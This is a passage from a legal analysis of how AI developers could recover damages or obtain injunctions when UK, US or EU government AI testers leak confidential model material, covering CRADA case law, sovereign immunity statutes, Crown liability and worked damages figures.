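The Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had repeatedly broken the agreement, both by informing competitors and by passing the information to its own officials who did not need it for the joint project. The second kind of breach is close to what happens in the running example when another British agency uses AISI's results to decide whether to buy the developer's product. A state that tests a model may well be a customer too. The memorandum that gives AISI access to Google DeepMind's models, for example, also discusses a possible "Gemini for Government" offer.

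Spectrum won partly because it had labelled its information carefully. The agreement protected only information that carried a proprietary label, and nearly all of Spectrum's drawings had one. Its prototypes had a warning stencilled on them in orange paint. The government argued that a clause required Spectrum to get written consent before handing over information it had developed earlier. The court rejected this argument, partly because Air Force officials had asked for some of that information. Another clause made Spectrum bear its own costs even if the Air Force broke the agreement. This stopped Spectrum from recovering its development costs but did not bar other damages.

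To value the secrets, which nobody had ever sold, the court asked what a willing buyer would have paid at the time of the breach. According to Seyfarth's *Court of Federal Claims details how to compute damages for misappropriation*, the court multiplied the number of conveyors the Air Force expected to buy by Spectrum's bid price and a reasonable profit margin, then discounted the result for the risk a buyer would have taken on. Spectrum's expert arrived at $1,721,373 and the government's at $477,008. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $1,211,754 in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States* (2011), using a profit margin of 15% and a discount rate of 17%. Spectrum had sued in August 2004, initially for $3.5 million.

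Another company, D'Andrea Brothers, proved a breach but recovered only its legal costs. It complained that the Marine Corps had publicly disparaged it, making it harder to market certain food trademarks under a CRADA. The government argued that the court could not award damages over an agreement under which no money changed hands, but the court disagreed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010). In the Court of Federal Claims' *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (2013), however, the government showed that the company would have lost its money anyway.

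An AI developer would find some losses easier to prove than others. The method in *Spectrum* could work for a leaked training technique, because a competitor might have paid for it and an expert could estimate the revenue it would bring. English courts may similarly base damages for breach of a confidentiality agreement on what the parties would have negotiated for a release from it, as the UK Supreme Court said in *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018). But no legitimate buyer is likely to want the design of someone else's safety filter. The developer would probably have to claim the cost of building a new one, and much of the harm from attacks in the meantime would fall on other people.

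### Terms that decide what a breach costs

The parties can avoid some of these difficulties by agreeing in advance on a fixed sum for particular breaches. The developer then doesn't have to litigate between experts whose figures differ by a factor of three or four. English courts enforce such a sum unless it is out of all proportion to the developer's legitimate interest. In return, the government will probably ask for a cap on its liability. Even a cap well above the cost of a test may be far below the value of a leading model.

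A British department will normally want English law and English courts, and a US agency will want federal law and the American courts that hear claims against the government. A developer that wants to bring its claim elsewhere needs an express waiver of immunity or an arbitration clause.

Developers may also want an indemnity, a promise to cover what they have to pay other people. If attackers used the leaked filter document to get round the filter, their victims might sue the developer. US agencies generally cannot make such a promise if it is open-ended. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit the government to spend more than Congress has appropriated, and nobody can know what an open-ended promise will cost. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court relied partly on that rule in refusing to find an implied promise to reimburse manufacturers of the herbicide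 Agent Orange for settling veterans' claims.

The Act does not prevent ordinary damages for breach of contract, and Congress has provided a permanent fund to pay them. Britain has no exact equivalent of the Act, but Treasury rules generally require departments to get approval before taking on large or unusual liabilities.

### What an unenforceable agreement still does

Marx's agreement was useless against the Army as a contract, but a similar document can still help a developer. It counts as a reasonable step to protect a trade secret, and it shows that the recipient knew the information was confidential. An AISI official who has signed a form, or opened a file with a confidentiality notice on every page, cannot plausibly claim to have thought the contents were free to use.

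The agreement can also put outsiders on notice. If the developer learns that a competitor has its filter document, it can send the competitor a copy of the agreement. The competitor can then no longer claim it didn't know the filter document was confidential, and it faces a claim for breach of confidence if it uses it. This works whether or not the agreement binds the British government, and the competitor may be easier to sue than the government.

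Evidence that both sides treated the material as confidential also helps an agency that wants to resist a freedom-of-information request. In the United States, the type of agreement can matter more than its wording, because a statute bars disclosure of confidential commercial information that a company supplies under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

### The clauses a developer needs

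AISI would probably accept many of the following terms without much argument, since companies ask each other for similar ones. It is more likely to resist limits on sharing within government, a waiver of immunity and large fixed payments. A developer has the most bargaining power before the first test, while it can still refuse to take part.

- The secrecy terms are legally binding, even if they sit inside a memorandum that otherwise is not.
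- The department contracts on behalf of the Crown, confirms in writing that the signatory has authority, and accepts that the duties pass to any successor.
- Only named people or teams may see the material, and each of them signs a personal undertaking. Sharing it with another department, a contractor or a foreign institute requires the developer's written consent.
- The testers may use the material only to evaluate specified models for specified risks. The agreement expressly rules out procurement decisions and intelligence operations. The *Spectrum* agreement let the Air Force make confidential use, for "government purposes", of information that Spectrum alone developed under it, and that phrase would cover both.
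- Protection extends to spoken briefings, to unmarked material that is obviously confidential, and to the reports that the testers write. Under the *Spectrum* agreement each side owned what it developed, and on those terms AISI would own its account of how to defeat the filter.
- If a law, court or legislature requires disclosure, the department warns the developer first and gives it time to object. The developer also sees planned publications in advance.
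- The department reports a suspected leak within a day or so and preserves its records of who opened what. An independent auditor holds the access logs, which should meet AISI's objection to letting companies watch its tests.
- The testers return or destroy the material when the work ends, and the duty of secrecy continues for as long as the information remains secret.
- The agreement names the governing law and the forum, includes any waiver or arbitration clause, and sets fixed sums for the most serious breaches. Any clause that leaves each side to bear its own costs applies only to the costs of taking part in the tests.

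## Can a developer sue a foreign state in its own country's courts?

A developer usually can't sue a foreign state at home unless the state has agreed to be sued. Leaked trade secrets fit poorly within the exceptions to state immunity in both American and British law. A developer's chances are best if it volunteered its model under a signed contract, and worst if a law compelled it to hand the model over. The most likely suit is by an American developer against Britain in an American court.

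### How the American statute works

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 governs every civil suit against a foreign state in the United States. American courts once gave foreign governments complete immunity. In 1952 the State Department adopted a narrower rule, which kept immunity for public acts but not for commercial ones. Congress later wrote that rule into the Act and had judges, instead of diplomats, decide whether a foreign state is immune.

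*The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (Stewart, 2018), a guide for federal judges, sets out the questions a court must settle first, including whether the defendant is a foreign state. Government departments normally count as the state itself, so a suit over AISI would be a suit against the United Kingdom. The developer must also deliver the court papers as the Act prescribes. Even if the state clearly did wrong, it is immune unless one of the Act's listed exceptions applies. If one applies, the state still gets extra time to respond and can insist on a trial without a jury.

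The developer must make an initial showing that an exception to immunity applies. Courts also decide immunity claim by claim, as Judge Collins explained in *Broidy Capital Management, LLC v. State of Qatar* (2020), so a trade-secret claim cannot proceed just because a contract claim fits an exception.

Five exceptions to immunity could matter to a developer, and waiver is the simplest. A state can waive immunity expressly or by implication, though courts are reluctant to find an implied waiver. The usual examples are agreeing to arbitrate, accepting that American law governs a contract, and answering a lawsuit without raising immunity. A testing agreement under California law might therefore let a developer sue in California, but AISI is more likely to insist on English law, which would not have that effect.

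The arbitration exception lets an American court enforce a state's agreement to arbitrate, or the resulting award. The arbitration must take place in the United States or fall under a treaty on recognising awards. Britain and the United States are both parties to the main such treaty, the New York Convention of 1958, so a developer could arbitrate in London and have an American court confirm the award. The developer would not have to prove that testing is a commercial activity. Arbitration is also usually private, which can help a developer avoid explaining its safety filter in open court.

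The expropriation exception fits leaks poorly. It covers property that a state has taken in violation of international law, and after a leak the developer still has its document, though it has lost the secrecy that made the document valuable. The Act also requires a link between the property and business in the United States. Appeals courts disagree about what link is enough when the defendant is the state itself. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Second and Fourth Circuits have followed the D.C. Circuit's narrow reading, while the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh have allowed more suits. The Supreme Court declined to take up the question in January 2026.

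The tort exception is narrow. It covers claims for money damages when a foreign official, acting within the scope of the job, causes personal injury or damage to or loss of property. Typical cases are car accidents. The Supreme Court has confined the exception to torts that occur in the United States, and the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, requires at least one entire tort to have occurred in the country. If an AISI official hands the filter document to a competitor in London, the British government's lawyers will argue that the tort happened in London. The developer would also have to persuade the judge that losing secrecy is a loss of property.

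Even a tort committed wholly in California may be excluded from the tort exception. The excluded claims include misrepresentation, deceit, interference with contract rights, libel, slander, malicious prosecution and abuse of process. So if an AISI official promised that nobody else would see a file, knowing this was false, the developer could not use the tort exception to sue over the lie. It also could not use the exception to sue over an official who persuaded one of its engineers to break a confidentiality agreement.

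The other exclusion protects discretionary acts. A court applies it if the official had a choice about what to do and the choice involved public policy. A decision to share test results with an intelligence agency would probably qualify. A leak that broke British law probably would not, because the Ninth Circuit has held that officials have no discretion to violate their own country's law. But the more clearly the official defied instructions, the easier it is for Britain to argue that the official was acting outside the scope of the job, in which case the tort exception does not apply either.

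### The commercial activity exception

These exclusions limit only the tort exception. A developer that can bring its claim under the commercial activity exception avoids them, which is why most of the argument would probably be about commerce. The exception applies if the suit is "based upon" any of the following:

- commercial activity that the state carries on in the United States;
- an act in the United States connected with the state's commercial activity elsewhere;
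- an act abroad, connected with commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States.

Under the Act, whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. The leading case is *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992). Argentina had issued bonds as part of a plan to stabilise its currency, then postponed payment when it ran short of dollars. The Supreme Court held that issuing the bonds was commercial, whatever Argentina's reasons for borrowing, because private companies issue bonds too and Argentina was acting like a participant in the market rather than its regulator. Postponing payment had a direct effect in the United States because some of the money was due in New York.

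The phrase "based upon" is as hard to apply as "commercial". In *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015, reproduced on FindLaw), a Californian who had bought a European rail pass from a travel agent in Massachusetts fell while boarding an Austrian state railway's train in Innsbruck and lost both legs. The sale of the pass was commercial and took place in America, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that her suit was based on what happened in Innsbruck, because judges must look to the core, or gravamen, of a suit.

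That place is harder to identify when the injury comes from a leaked secret. It could be the London office where an official copied the file, or the California laboratory where a competitor used it.

### Stolen designs and stolen emails

Two appeals courts have considered foreign states and misused trade secrets, and they reached opposite results.

BP, the British oil company, owned a secret process for making acetic acid, a chemical used in paints and plastics. In the mid-1990s it learned that American equipment makers had received specifications for a new Chinese plant. The specifications closely resembled BP's own, and some reproduced its typing errors. The plant belonged to Sopo, a company owned by the Chinese government, and another state-owned firm, SPECO, was buying the equipment. BP sued both companies in Missouri in February 1999.

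Sopo claimed immunity, and the trial judge agreed, viewing the case as one about a theft somewhere outside the United States and later use of the technology in China. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Missouri, reversed. Judge Bye explained in *BP Chemicals Ltd. v. Jiangsu Sopo Corporation (Group) Ltd* (2002) that Missouri law treats disclosing a trade secret as a separate wrong from stealing it. BP alleged that SPECO, acting for Sopo, had disclosed its secrets to American suppliers while shopping for equipment, and buying equipment is plainly commercial.

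The court had assumed that BP's allegations were true. When BP had to produce evidence, it could not show that SPECO was Sopo's agent, because the contracts left the plant's design and the choice of suppliers to SPECO. But at least twenty of Sopo's own employees visited at least eleven American suppliers between 1994 and 1996, where they inspected and tested equipment built from the copied specifications. Judge Bye held in *BP Chemicals Ltd. v. Jiangsu SOPO Corporation (Group) Ltd* (2005) that these visits were enough to defeat immunity.

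In *Broidy*, Elliott Broidy, a Californian investor and prominent critic of Qatar, alleged that Qatari agents broke into his firm's servers thousands of times in early 2018 and passed his documents to American newspapers. His claims included misappropriation of trade secrets under federal and Californian law. The Ninth Circuit accepted his account for the purposes of the appeal but still held that Qatar was immune.

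The tort exception did not apply because it excludes discretionary acts. Broidy pointed out that hacking is a crime in the United States, but Judge Collins said that only Qatari law, or perhaps international law, could limit Qatar's discretion. Neither side disputed that Qatari law allows government agents to hack foreigners on official orders, and the court knew of no clear international rule against peacetime spying. Qatar's aim of improving its standing in the United States was a matter of public policy.

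The commercial exception did not apply because private businesses do not ordinarily engage in espionage. Qatar's hiring of a public relations firm was commercial, but Broidy was not suing over the hiring. He also argued that the stolen files included trade secrets, but the court said their value to him did not matter because he had not alleged that Qatar used them commercially. It distinguished a state that steals a business rival's secrets and uses them against the rival from one that publishes a critic's papers to embarrass him.

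The cases therefore differ mainly in what each state did with the information. Sopo used BP's designs in meetings with American suppliers to buy equipment, as any chemical company might, while Qatar used Broidy's documents in a political campaign. Sopo's status as a company did not matter at this stage, because the Act defines a foreign state to include companies that a state owns.

*BP Chemicals* is a weaker precedent since *Sachs*. The Eighth Circuit required only one element of BP's claim to involve commerce in the United States, an approach the Supreme Court rejected in *Sachs* as "flatly incompatible" with its earlier case law. A court hearing BP's claim today might well agree with the trial judge that the core of the case was a theft abroad and a factory in China. An American developer could fall back on arguing that the leak had a direct effect in the United States, an argument largely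 unavailable to BP, an English company. Lost profits at the developer's American headquarters would probably not be enough, because courts generally do not treat a financial loss as a direct effect merely because the company that suffers it is American. Evidence that a competitor used the leaked filter design in California would be much stronger.

BP's victories on immunity also did not resolve the case quickly. BP won a $16 million judgment against SPECO, which did not defend itself and no longer existed by 2005. In 2006, according to Judge Perry in *BP Chemicals Limited v. Jiangsu Sopo Corporation*, Sopo was still asking the trial court to dismiss the case. One of its arguments was *forum non conveniens*, the rule that lets a judge dismiss a case that belongs in another country's courts. Expert witnesses had disagreed about whether BP could get a fair hearing in China. Britain could make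 the same argument more easily, because few American judges would doubt the fairness of the English courts.

*United States v. Pangang* (2025) shows that state ownership does not always bring immunity. Prosecutors accused Pangang, a Chinese metals group, of conspiring to obtain DuPont's secret method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. IP Update's *Paint It White* reports that the group claimed immunity under both the Act and the common law (rules developed by judges rather than set by statute), arguing that the Chinese government ultimately owned and controlled it. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. IP Update's *Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA)* reports that in an earlier appeal, the companies had failed to show that they were instrumentalities of the Chinese state.

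*Pangang* would be of little help to a developer complaining about AISI. It was a criminal case, which only the US government could bring, and the White House may not want to prosecute an ally's officials or companies over a leak. Britain also wouldn't have the difficulty Pangang had in proving its connection to the state, because AISI is part of a government department. The case would be more useful against a state-owned competitor that received the leaked document.

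### Is testing a model commercial?

No court has ruled on whether a government that tests an AI model is engaged in commerce, so the parties would have to argue the point from these cases.

The developer's strongest argument is that private organisations do the same work. METR and Apollo Research, for example, test models for developers, sometimes before release, agree to keep information confidential, and report what they find. AISI does much the same, and it cannot order a developer to take part. Under *Weltover*, AISI's public purpose shouldn't matter any more than Argentina's wish to stabilise its currency did.

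Britain would reply that commerce means trade, and that AISI neither charges for its tests nor pays for access. METR, as a non-profit, is also an imperfect example of a commercial actor. Judges can also consider the context of a state's conduct, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Broidy*. Some tests for weapons risks use classified knowledge that a private firm could not lawfully obtain, and a tester that briefs ministers and security agencies on the results looks less like a consultant.

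The developer has the stronger argument if it has a signed contract. A suit for breach of a confidentiality agreement is based on the broken promise, and companies routinely make such promises to each other. The lack of a fee seems a minor objection, since both sides still get something of value. AISI sees an unreleased model, and the developer learns about weaknesses it can fix. If there is only a non-binding memorandum, the developer has to sue over the leak itself, and the government's purpose in using the information becomes harder to ignore.

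If an official passes the filter document to a competitor, the disclosure could look commercial, particularly if the government hoped to help a British company. The case would be harder if the official did it for a bribe, because Britain could say the act was not its own. If another department uses the test results to decide which model to buy, the developer can point to *BP Chemicals*, where the misuse was also part of a purchase. Its case would be much weaker if an intelligence agency used the results to plan an operation, since *Broidy* treats intelligence work as something only states do. Releasing the results under freedom-of-information law is also a public act that a private firm has no power to perform.

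Besides proving that testing is commercial, the developer must show a connection with the United States. It could point to the San Francisco office that AISI said in 2024 it would open, and to its own American servers if AISI's testers connect to them. A contract could strengthen the connection by requiring AISI to return or delete files in the United States, much as Argentina's bonds were payable in New York. But if an official in London gave a British competitor a document stored in London, American courts would probably not hear the case under *Sachs*.

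Testing that the law compels is different, because a court may treat it as regulation. In September 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a suit against Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that two American internet forums had asked the court to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them. Ofcom had demanded 4chan's assessment of the risks from illegal content and then fined the forum for not answering. Judge Rudolph Contreras held that Ofcom's actions were regulation and not the kind of thing a private business does.

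The forums had made two arguments that Ofcom was acting commercially. Katten's *dear ofcom your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster* describes the first, that Ofcom trades with platforms because it charges them fees. The second, according to Mondaq's copy of the article, was that only private parties may lawfully moderate content in the United States. Neither argument worked. A demand for a company's risk assessment is very close to a demand for a model and its test results, so a developer that objects to compulsory testing should expect the same result.

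Some testing falls between the two. A developer may volunteer because it expects the government to pass a law if no developers do, or because cooperating helps it show that it complies with an existing law. A judge would probably ask whether the government could have punished the developer for refusing. If so, the arrangement starts to look like regulation, even if both sides signed a contract.

Even if a foreign state is immune from suit, a developer can still defend itself at home. Contreras wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". If Ofcom sues in the United States to collect its fines, the forums can argue that American courts need not enforce foreign penalties. Preston Byrne, who represents 4chan, regards this as a victory. His *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) quotes Ofcom's chief executive telling Parliament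 that Ofcom might have to accept that it could not recover money if foreign courts obstructed it. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reports that companies had by then paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Online Safety Act since March 2025.

This defence helps a large AI developer less than it helps 4chan, which has no presence abroad. A European regulator can still act against a company with offices, bank accounts and paying customers in Europe, even if the company wins in Washington. The defence also concerns fines, and it does nothing about information that has already leaked.

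Congress could create an exception to immunity for AI testers. According to Byrne, who supports both bills, the pending GRANITE Act and HOMEFRONT Act would remove immunity from foreign agencies that try to censor Americans. Neither bill seems to help a developer, because leaking a trade secret is not censorship, but they show how Congress might write such an exception. Other countries might respond by opening their courts to suits against CAISI.

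### Suing the United States in London

If a CAISI evaluator leaked material from Google DeepMind, the company might want to sue the United States in England, where it is headquartered. The State Immunity Act 1978 would govern the case. Like its American counterpart, the Act presumes immunity and lists exceptions, but its wording differs in ways that matter for trade secrets.

The exception for intellectual property is little help because it omits trade secrets and confidential information. It allows suits over a state's infringement in Britain of patents, trade marks, designs, plant breeders' rights and copyright, and some disputes over business names. A document describing a safety filter is also a copyright work, so if an American official copied it in Britain without permission, a copyright claim could proceed. But that claim would address only the copying, and most of the developer's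 loss comes from what other people learned by reading the document.

The British tort exception is narrower than the American one. It covers death, personal injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property, and the harmful act must have taken place in Britain. In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2022) the High Court let a dissident sue over spyware on his phones, but he claimed it had caused him psychiatric injury. A company cannot suffer psychiatric injury, and a leaked file is not tangible property.

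The remaining exception covers commercial transactions, and the British statute's version is somewhat more favorable to a developer with a contract. It defines a commercial transaction to include any contract for the supply of goods or services, whatever the state's reasons for making it. DeepMind could argue that CAISI supplied a service by testing the model and reporting the results. The United States would answer that it was collecting information for its own purposes and supplied nothing. If the contract did not fit this definition, the court would ask whether the United States had acted in the exercise of sovereign authority. English judges decide that from the whole context, following *I Congreso del Partido* (1981), and the classified setting of some CAISI tests would not help DeepMind.

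The British statute can also allow a suit over a contract that a state must perform at least partly in Britain, even if the contract is not commercial. The state keeps its immunity in some cases where it made the contract at home under its own administrative law. CAISI would mostly keep or break its promises in America, but a duty to delete copies held in London might be enough for a suit over those copies.

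A London developer can also ask the United States to agree in writing to the jurisdiction of the English courts, or to arbitrate. Under the State Immunity Act, a clause that only chooses English law does not count as consent. The Act also forbids English courts to grant an injunction against a foreign state unless the state agrees in writing. This may be the Act's worst feature for a developer, because a company that learns CAISI will publish the company's filter design in a few days wants an order to stop publication, and a later claim for damages is a poor substitute.

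### The European Union in American courts

The European Union is not a state, but it may still have sovereign immunity in US courts. In *European Community v. RJR Nabisco* (2014), the EU's predecessor accused a tobacco company of helping to launder money. To decide whether the Community could sue in federal court, the Second Circuit applied the definition in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act and held that the Community was an agency or instrumentality of foreign states. The Supreme Court later ruled for the tobacco company on other grounds. If other courts adopt the Second Circuit's reasoning, the EU is presumed immune, subject to the usual exceptions.

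The result would probably be similar if a court treated the EU as an international organisation. A separate statute gives certain organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this means the immunity governments have today, with its exception for commercial activity, and not the complete immunity they had in 1945, when Congress passed the statute. The plaintiffs, Indian villagers and fishermen, had sued the corporation, which is part of the World Bank Group, over a power plant it had financed. They still lost when the case went back to the lower courts, because their suit was based mainly on conduct in India.

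The larger obstacle for a developer with a complaint about the AI Office is that the European Commission is regulating, as Ofcom was, when it uses its powers under the AI Act to demand access to a model. A claim over help that the developer gave voluntarily under the Code of Practice is slightly more promising. But the Code exists to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act, so a judge may well see the office's work under the Code as regulation too.

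### Collecting the money

A developer that overcomes a state's immunity from suit and wins damages still has to collect them, and the state's property has a separate immunity. Stewart warns that the rules on seizing property are in some respects stricter than those on hearing the case, so a court may be able to award damages against a state without being able to make it pay.

In the United States, a creditor can generally seize a foreign state's property only if the state uses it for commercial activity there. In a case like this, the creditor also needs one of three further grounds: the state has waived its immunity from seizure, the property was used for the activity that the suit is about, or the creditor holds an arbitration award. A waiver of immunity from suit does not necessarily include immunity from seizure. If a court had decided that AISI's testing was commercial, the developer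 might be able to seize the equipment in AISI's San Francisco office, which would be worth very little compared with a leaked training method. With an arbitration award, it could try to seize any British government property in commercial use in America.

A foreign state may not have much property in the United States that a creditor can take. Treaties protect embassies and consulates, and the Act gives extra protection to military property and to central banks' own funds. American courts also presume that a state-owned company is separate from its government, so a developer could not normally collect Britain's debt from a British public corporation. If a body counts as an agency or instrumentality and does business in the United States, a creditor can reach its other property there as well. This could make the EU slightly easier to collect from than Britain.

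Investors who held defaulted Argentine bonds spent more than a decade trying to collect on judgments against Argentina, even though it had waived its immunity in the bond contracts. Britain would probably pay a final judgment much sooner, because it depends on American companies to volunteer their models for testing, and failing to pay one of them could make them less willing to do so.

The British rules differ mainly in requiring no link between the property and the claim. A creditor with an English judgment can seize any property that a foreign state currently uses, or intends to use, for commercial purposes. The state's ambassador can certify that particular property is not in commercial use, and the creditor then has to prove otherwise. In *Alcom v Republic of Colombia* (1984), the House of Lords refused to let a creditor seize money in an embassy's bank account because the account paid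 for running the embassy, even though some of the money went on ordinary goods and services.

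## Can a developer win in the testing state's courts?

State immunity does not prevent a developer from suing a government in that government's own courts. Companies and individuals have won such cases, though seldom quickly and often for modest sums. Each government limits suits against itself differently. Britain's limits on claims for money are fairly mild, but its judges cannot always order the government to stop doing something. The EU's courts seem readier to halt a publication. The United States has the biggest gaps in recourse, because a developer there can bring only the types of claim that Congress has allowed courts to hear.

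| | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claims | Breach of contract; breach of confidence; judicial review | Damages under Article 340 of the EU treaty; annulment of a decision | Breach of contract; taking of property; tort |
| Can a foreign company sue? | Yes, though it may have to put up security for costs | Yes | For contract and takings, yes if its own state lets Americans sue; for tort, not over an injury suffered abroad |
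| Remedies | Damages; a declaration; an injunction in judicial review only | Damages; an order suspending a decision | Damages; an order setting aside an agency's decision |
| Main obstacle | Making the Crown answer for an official who acted alone | Proving a sufficiently serious breach, and choosing the right court | Finding a claim that Congress has allowed |

### Suing the Cabinet Office

Until 1948, a company needed royal permission to sue the British Crown for breach of contract and could not sue it at all in tort (a civil wrong other than breach of contract). The *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* ended both rules. The Crown is now liable for torts that its servants and agents commit as if it were a private person, and the Act does not distinguish between British and foreign claimants. A judge may order a company based abroad to put up security for the government's legal costs, but a large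 AI developer could easily afford that.

The claimant sues a department from an official list. The latest version, the Cabinet Office's *List of Authorised Government Departments* (20 August 2026), includes the Cabinet Office but omits DSIT, which ran AISI until July. A developer with an older agreement should therefore sue the Cabinet Office, or the Attorney General if there is reasonable doubt about which department to sue.

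A developer with a binding contract can sue for breach of it. One without a contract would rely on breach of confidence, for which Mr Justice Megarry set out the modern test in *Coco v Clark* (1969). The developer must show that the recipient misused confidential information. It may also have to show that it suffered harm, a point Megarry left open, and it will have to do so anyway if it wants substantial damages.

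Under the Crown Proceedings Act, a company can sue the Crown over a patent, trade mark, design or copyright only if the official infringed it with the Crown's authority. An official who secretly copied the filter document for a competitor would lack that authority, so a copyright claim against the Crown would fail. The authority condition does not apply to trade secrets, because the Act does not list them.

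### An off-the-record briefing

The most useful British precedent involves film investments. On 14 June 2012 David Hartnett, the top tax official at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), met two journalists from The Times to talk about tax avoidance. They agreed that the conversation was off the record. Hartnett discussed Patrick McKenna, whose company Ingenious Media had promoted film tax relief schemes. A week later The Times quoted a "senior Revenue official" who called McKenna "a big risk for us". Hartnett had also called film schemes "scams for scumbags", but the paper did not print that. HMRC had not yet formally decided whether to challenge the schemes.

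McKenna and his company lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. Both courts asked only whether Hartnett could rationally have thought that the briefing would help HMRC collect tax, and decided that he could. McKenna and his company then won unanimously in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Ingenious Media Holdings plc and another)* (2016). Lord Toulson held that the lower courts had asked the wrong question, because public bodies are subject to the ordinary law of confidentiality and judges must decide for themselves whether an official broke a confidence. Neither HMRC's wish for good relations with the press nor its hope that the journalists might reveal other tax schemes in return justified the briefing.

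The agreement to speak off the record was no defence either. Lord Toulson said that passing on a secret in confidence is still passing it on, and "every schoolchild knows that this is how secrets get passed on". Likewise, an AISI official who described a developer's filter to a friend at another company could not defend the disclosure by saying the friend had agreed to keep it secret.

The judgment also helps developers when information is misused inside government. The UK Supreme Court relied on an older principle that a body which receives confidential information under a legal power, or to carry out a public duty, must generally not use it for other purposes. AISI tests models to protect the public. If another department used its results to negotiate a lower price for the developer's product, the developer could argue that the government had broken this principle, even though nothing had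 leaked. This is probably the best argument for a developer that has only a memorandum. Parliament can override the principle, but only in clear words. Lord Toulson refused to read vague words about HMRC's "functions" as permission to brief journalists.

Some disclosures would still be lawful. Lord Toulson discussed *W v Egdell* (1990), in which a psychiatrist hired by a patient in a secure hospital was so worried by what he found that he sent his report to the hospital's director. The courts held that he was justified, though he could not lawfully have sent it to someone with no responsibility for the patient's care. By analogy, an AISI tester who found that a model could help someone make a pathogen could probably warn the officials responsible for biosecurity, but would find it harder to defend telling a newspaper.

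*Ingenious Media* has two limits as a precedent for developers. First, HMRC had a statutory duty of confidentiality, and AISI may not have an equivalent. Practitioners writing in Tax Journal (2016) expected successful claims against HMRC to remain limited, because breach of a statutory duty does not always give the victim a private claim. But they found it noteworthy how readily the court applied the common law, which applies to AISI as well as HMRC. Second, the judgment did not fix a remedy. More than four years after the interview, the court was still asking both sides for written submissions on what order to make.

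### An official who acts alone

Hartnett thought he was serving HMRC's interests. If an official instead sold the filter document to a competitor, it is less clear that the Crown would have to pay. An English employer is normally liable for an employee's wrong only if it was closely connected with the job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor at Morrisons published the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues. He had the data only because his job was to send it to the company's external accountants. The Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

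The government's lawyers would rely heavily on this case. The developer could answer that AISI itself owed the duty of secrecy, and that the official got the document because AISI had failed to control who could open it. This argument would be strongest if AISI had ignored its own security rules. A contract would protect the developer better, because a department that promises to keep a document secret can be in breach whatever the official's motive. The developer should make sure the contract says so.

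The Crown may also not be liable for leaks by visiting staff. Under the *Crown Proceedings Act 1947*, it is liable in tort for an officer's acts only if it appointed the officer and either UK public funds paid the whole salary or the Treasury certifies that they normally would. If a CAISI scientist on exchange at AISI leaked the document while still paid by the US government, the British government might argue that it was not responsible. A contract can also deal with this by making the department liable for everyone it lets see the material.

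### Stopping the government in time

If the developer learns that AISI is about to publish its filter design, it will want an injunction, but under the Act a judge in ordinary civil proceedings cannot grant one against the Crown, or against an official if the effect would be the same. The judge can only declare what the parties' rights are. The rule is less harsh than it looks, because British governments normally obey declarations and courts have been able to make interim ones since 1999, but ignoring a declaration is not contempt of court.

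Judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body has acted lawfully, is a way around the rule. In *M v Home Office* (1993), the House of Lords held that judges can grant injunctions against ministers in judicial review, and found the Home Secretary in contempt for disobeying an order to bring back a deported asylum seeker. McKenna and his company also used judicial review, although Lord Toulson regarded their case as essentially a simple claim for breach of confidence. A developer could probably do the same and ask for an injunction at the outset. It would need the court's permission to proceed, and would have to apply promptly and no later than three months after the decision it is challenging. If AISI had promised in writing not to publish, the developer could also argue that breaking the promise was an abuse of power.

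National security law weakens both kinds of case. If an intelligence agency used the test results and the government said the agency had acted under the Crown's prerogative powers for the defence of the realm, a secretary of state could certify that the act was necessary, and the court would have to accept the certificate. A 2013 statute also lets courts hear sensitive evidence in sessions closed to the developer and its own lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer represents the developer's interests in those sessions.

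A developer that wins damages should have little trouble collecting them. The Act bars creditors from seizing Crown property, but it requires the department to pay what the court has ordered, with interest.

### What the leaked filter document would be worth

Suppose the developer in the running example sues the Cabinet Office in London because an AISI official gave the filter document to a competitor. The following invented figures show how a court might calculate the damages.

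The document cuts the time the competitor needs to build an equally good filter from nine months to three, and the cost from £3 million to £1 million. Reaching customers six months sooner also earns the competitor £6 million in profit, at £1 million a month, so the document is worth £8 million to it in total. If the developer would have agreed to license the design for half of that benefit, the notional licence fee is £4 million.

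The developer may prefer to claim for its lost lead. Before the leak, it was earning an extra £2 million a month in profit from customers who chose it for its filter. Losing them six months early comes to £12 million, but some might have left anyway. Where a loss depends on what other people would have done, English courts can award a share of the loss that reflects the chance it would have been avoided. If the judge thinks there was a 60% chance that the customers would have stayed, the developer gets £7.2 million. It cannot recover both this and the licence fee.

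| | Notional licence fee | Lost lead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | £2m saved + (6 months × £1m) = £8m | 6 months × £2m = £12m |
| Adjustment | Half to the developer | 60% chance |
| Damages | £4m | £7.2m |
| Damages if the developer was due to replace the filter after three months | £2.5m | £3.6m |

The last row matters because AI developers replace their products often. A design that would have been obsolete in three months gives the competitor less of a head start, and the developer loses less business, so both figures fall sharply. The figure for the developer's lost lead falls faster because the competitor still saves the £2 million in engineering costs.

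The government would also dispute the licence fee on another ground. The fee depends on what the two sides would have agreed, and the Cabinet Office could say that, because it does not sell AI filters, permission to give the document away was worth nothing to it. The developer would reply that a sensible owner sets its price by the harm disclosure would do. It is not settled which argument is right.

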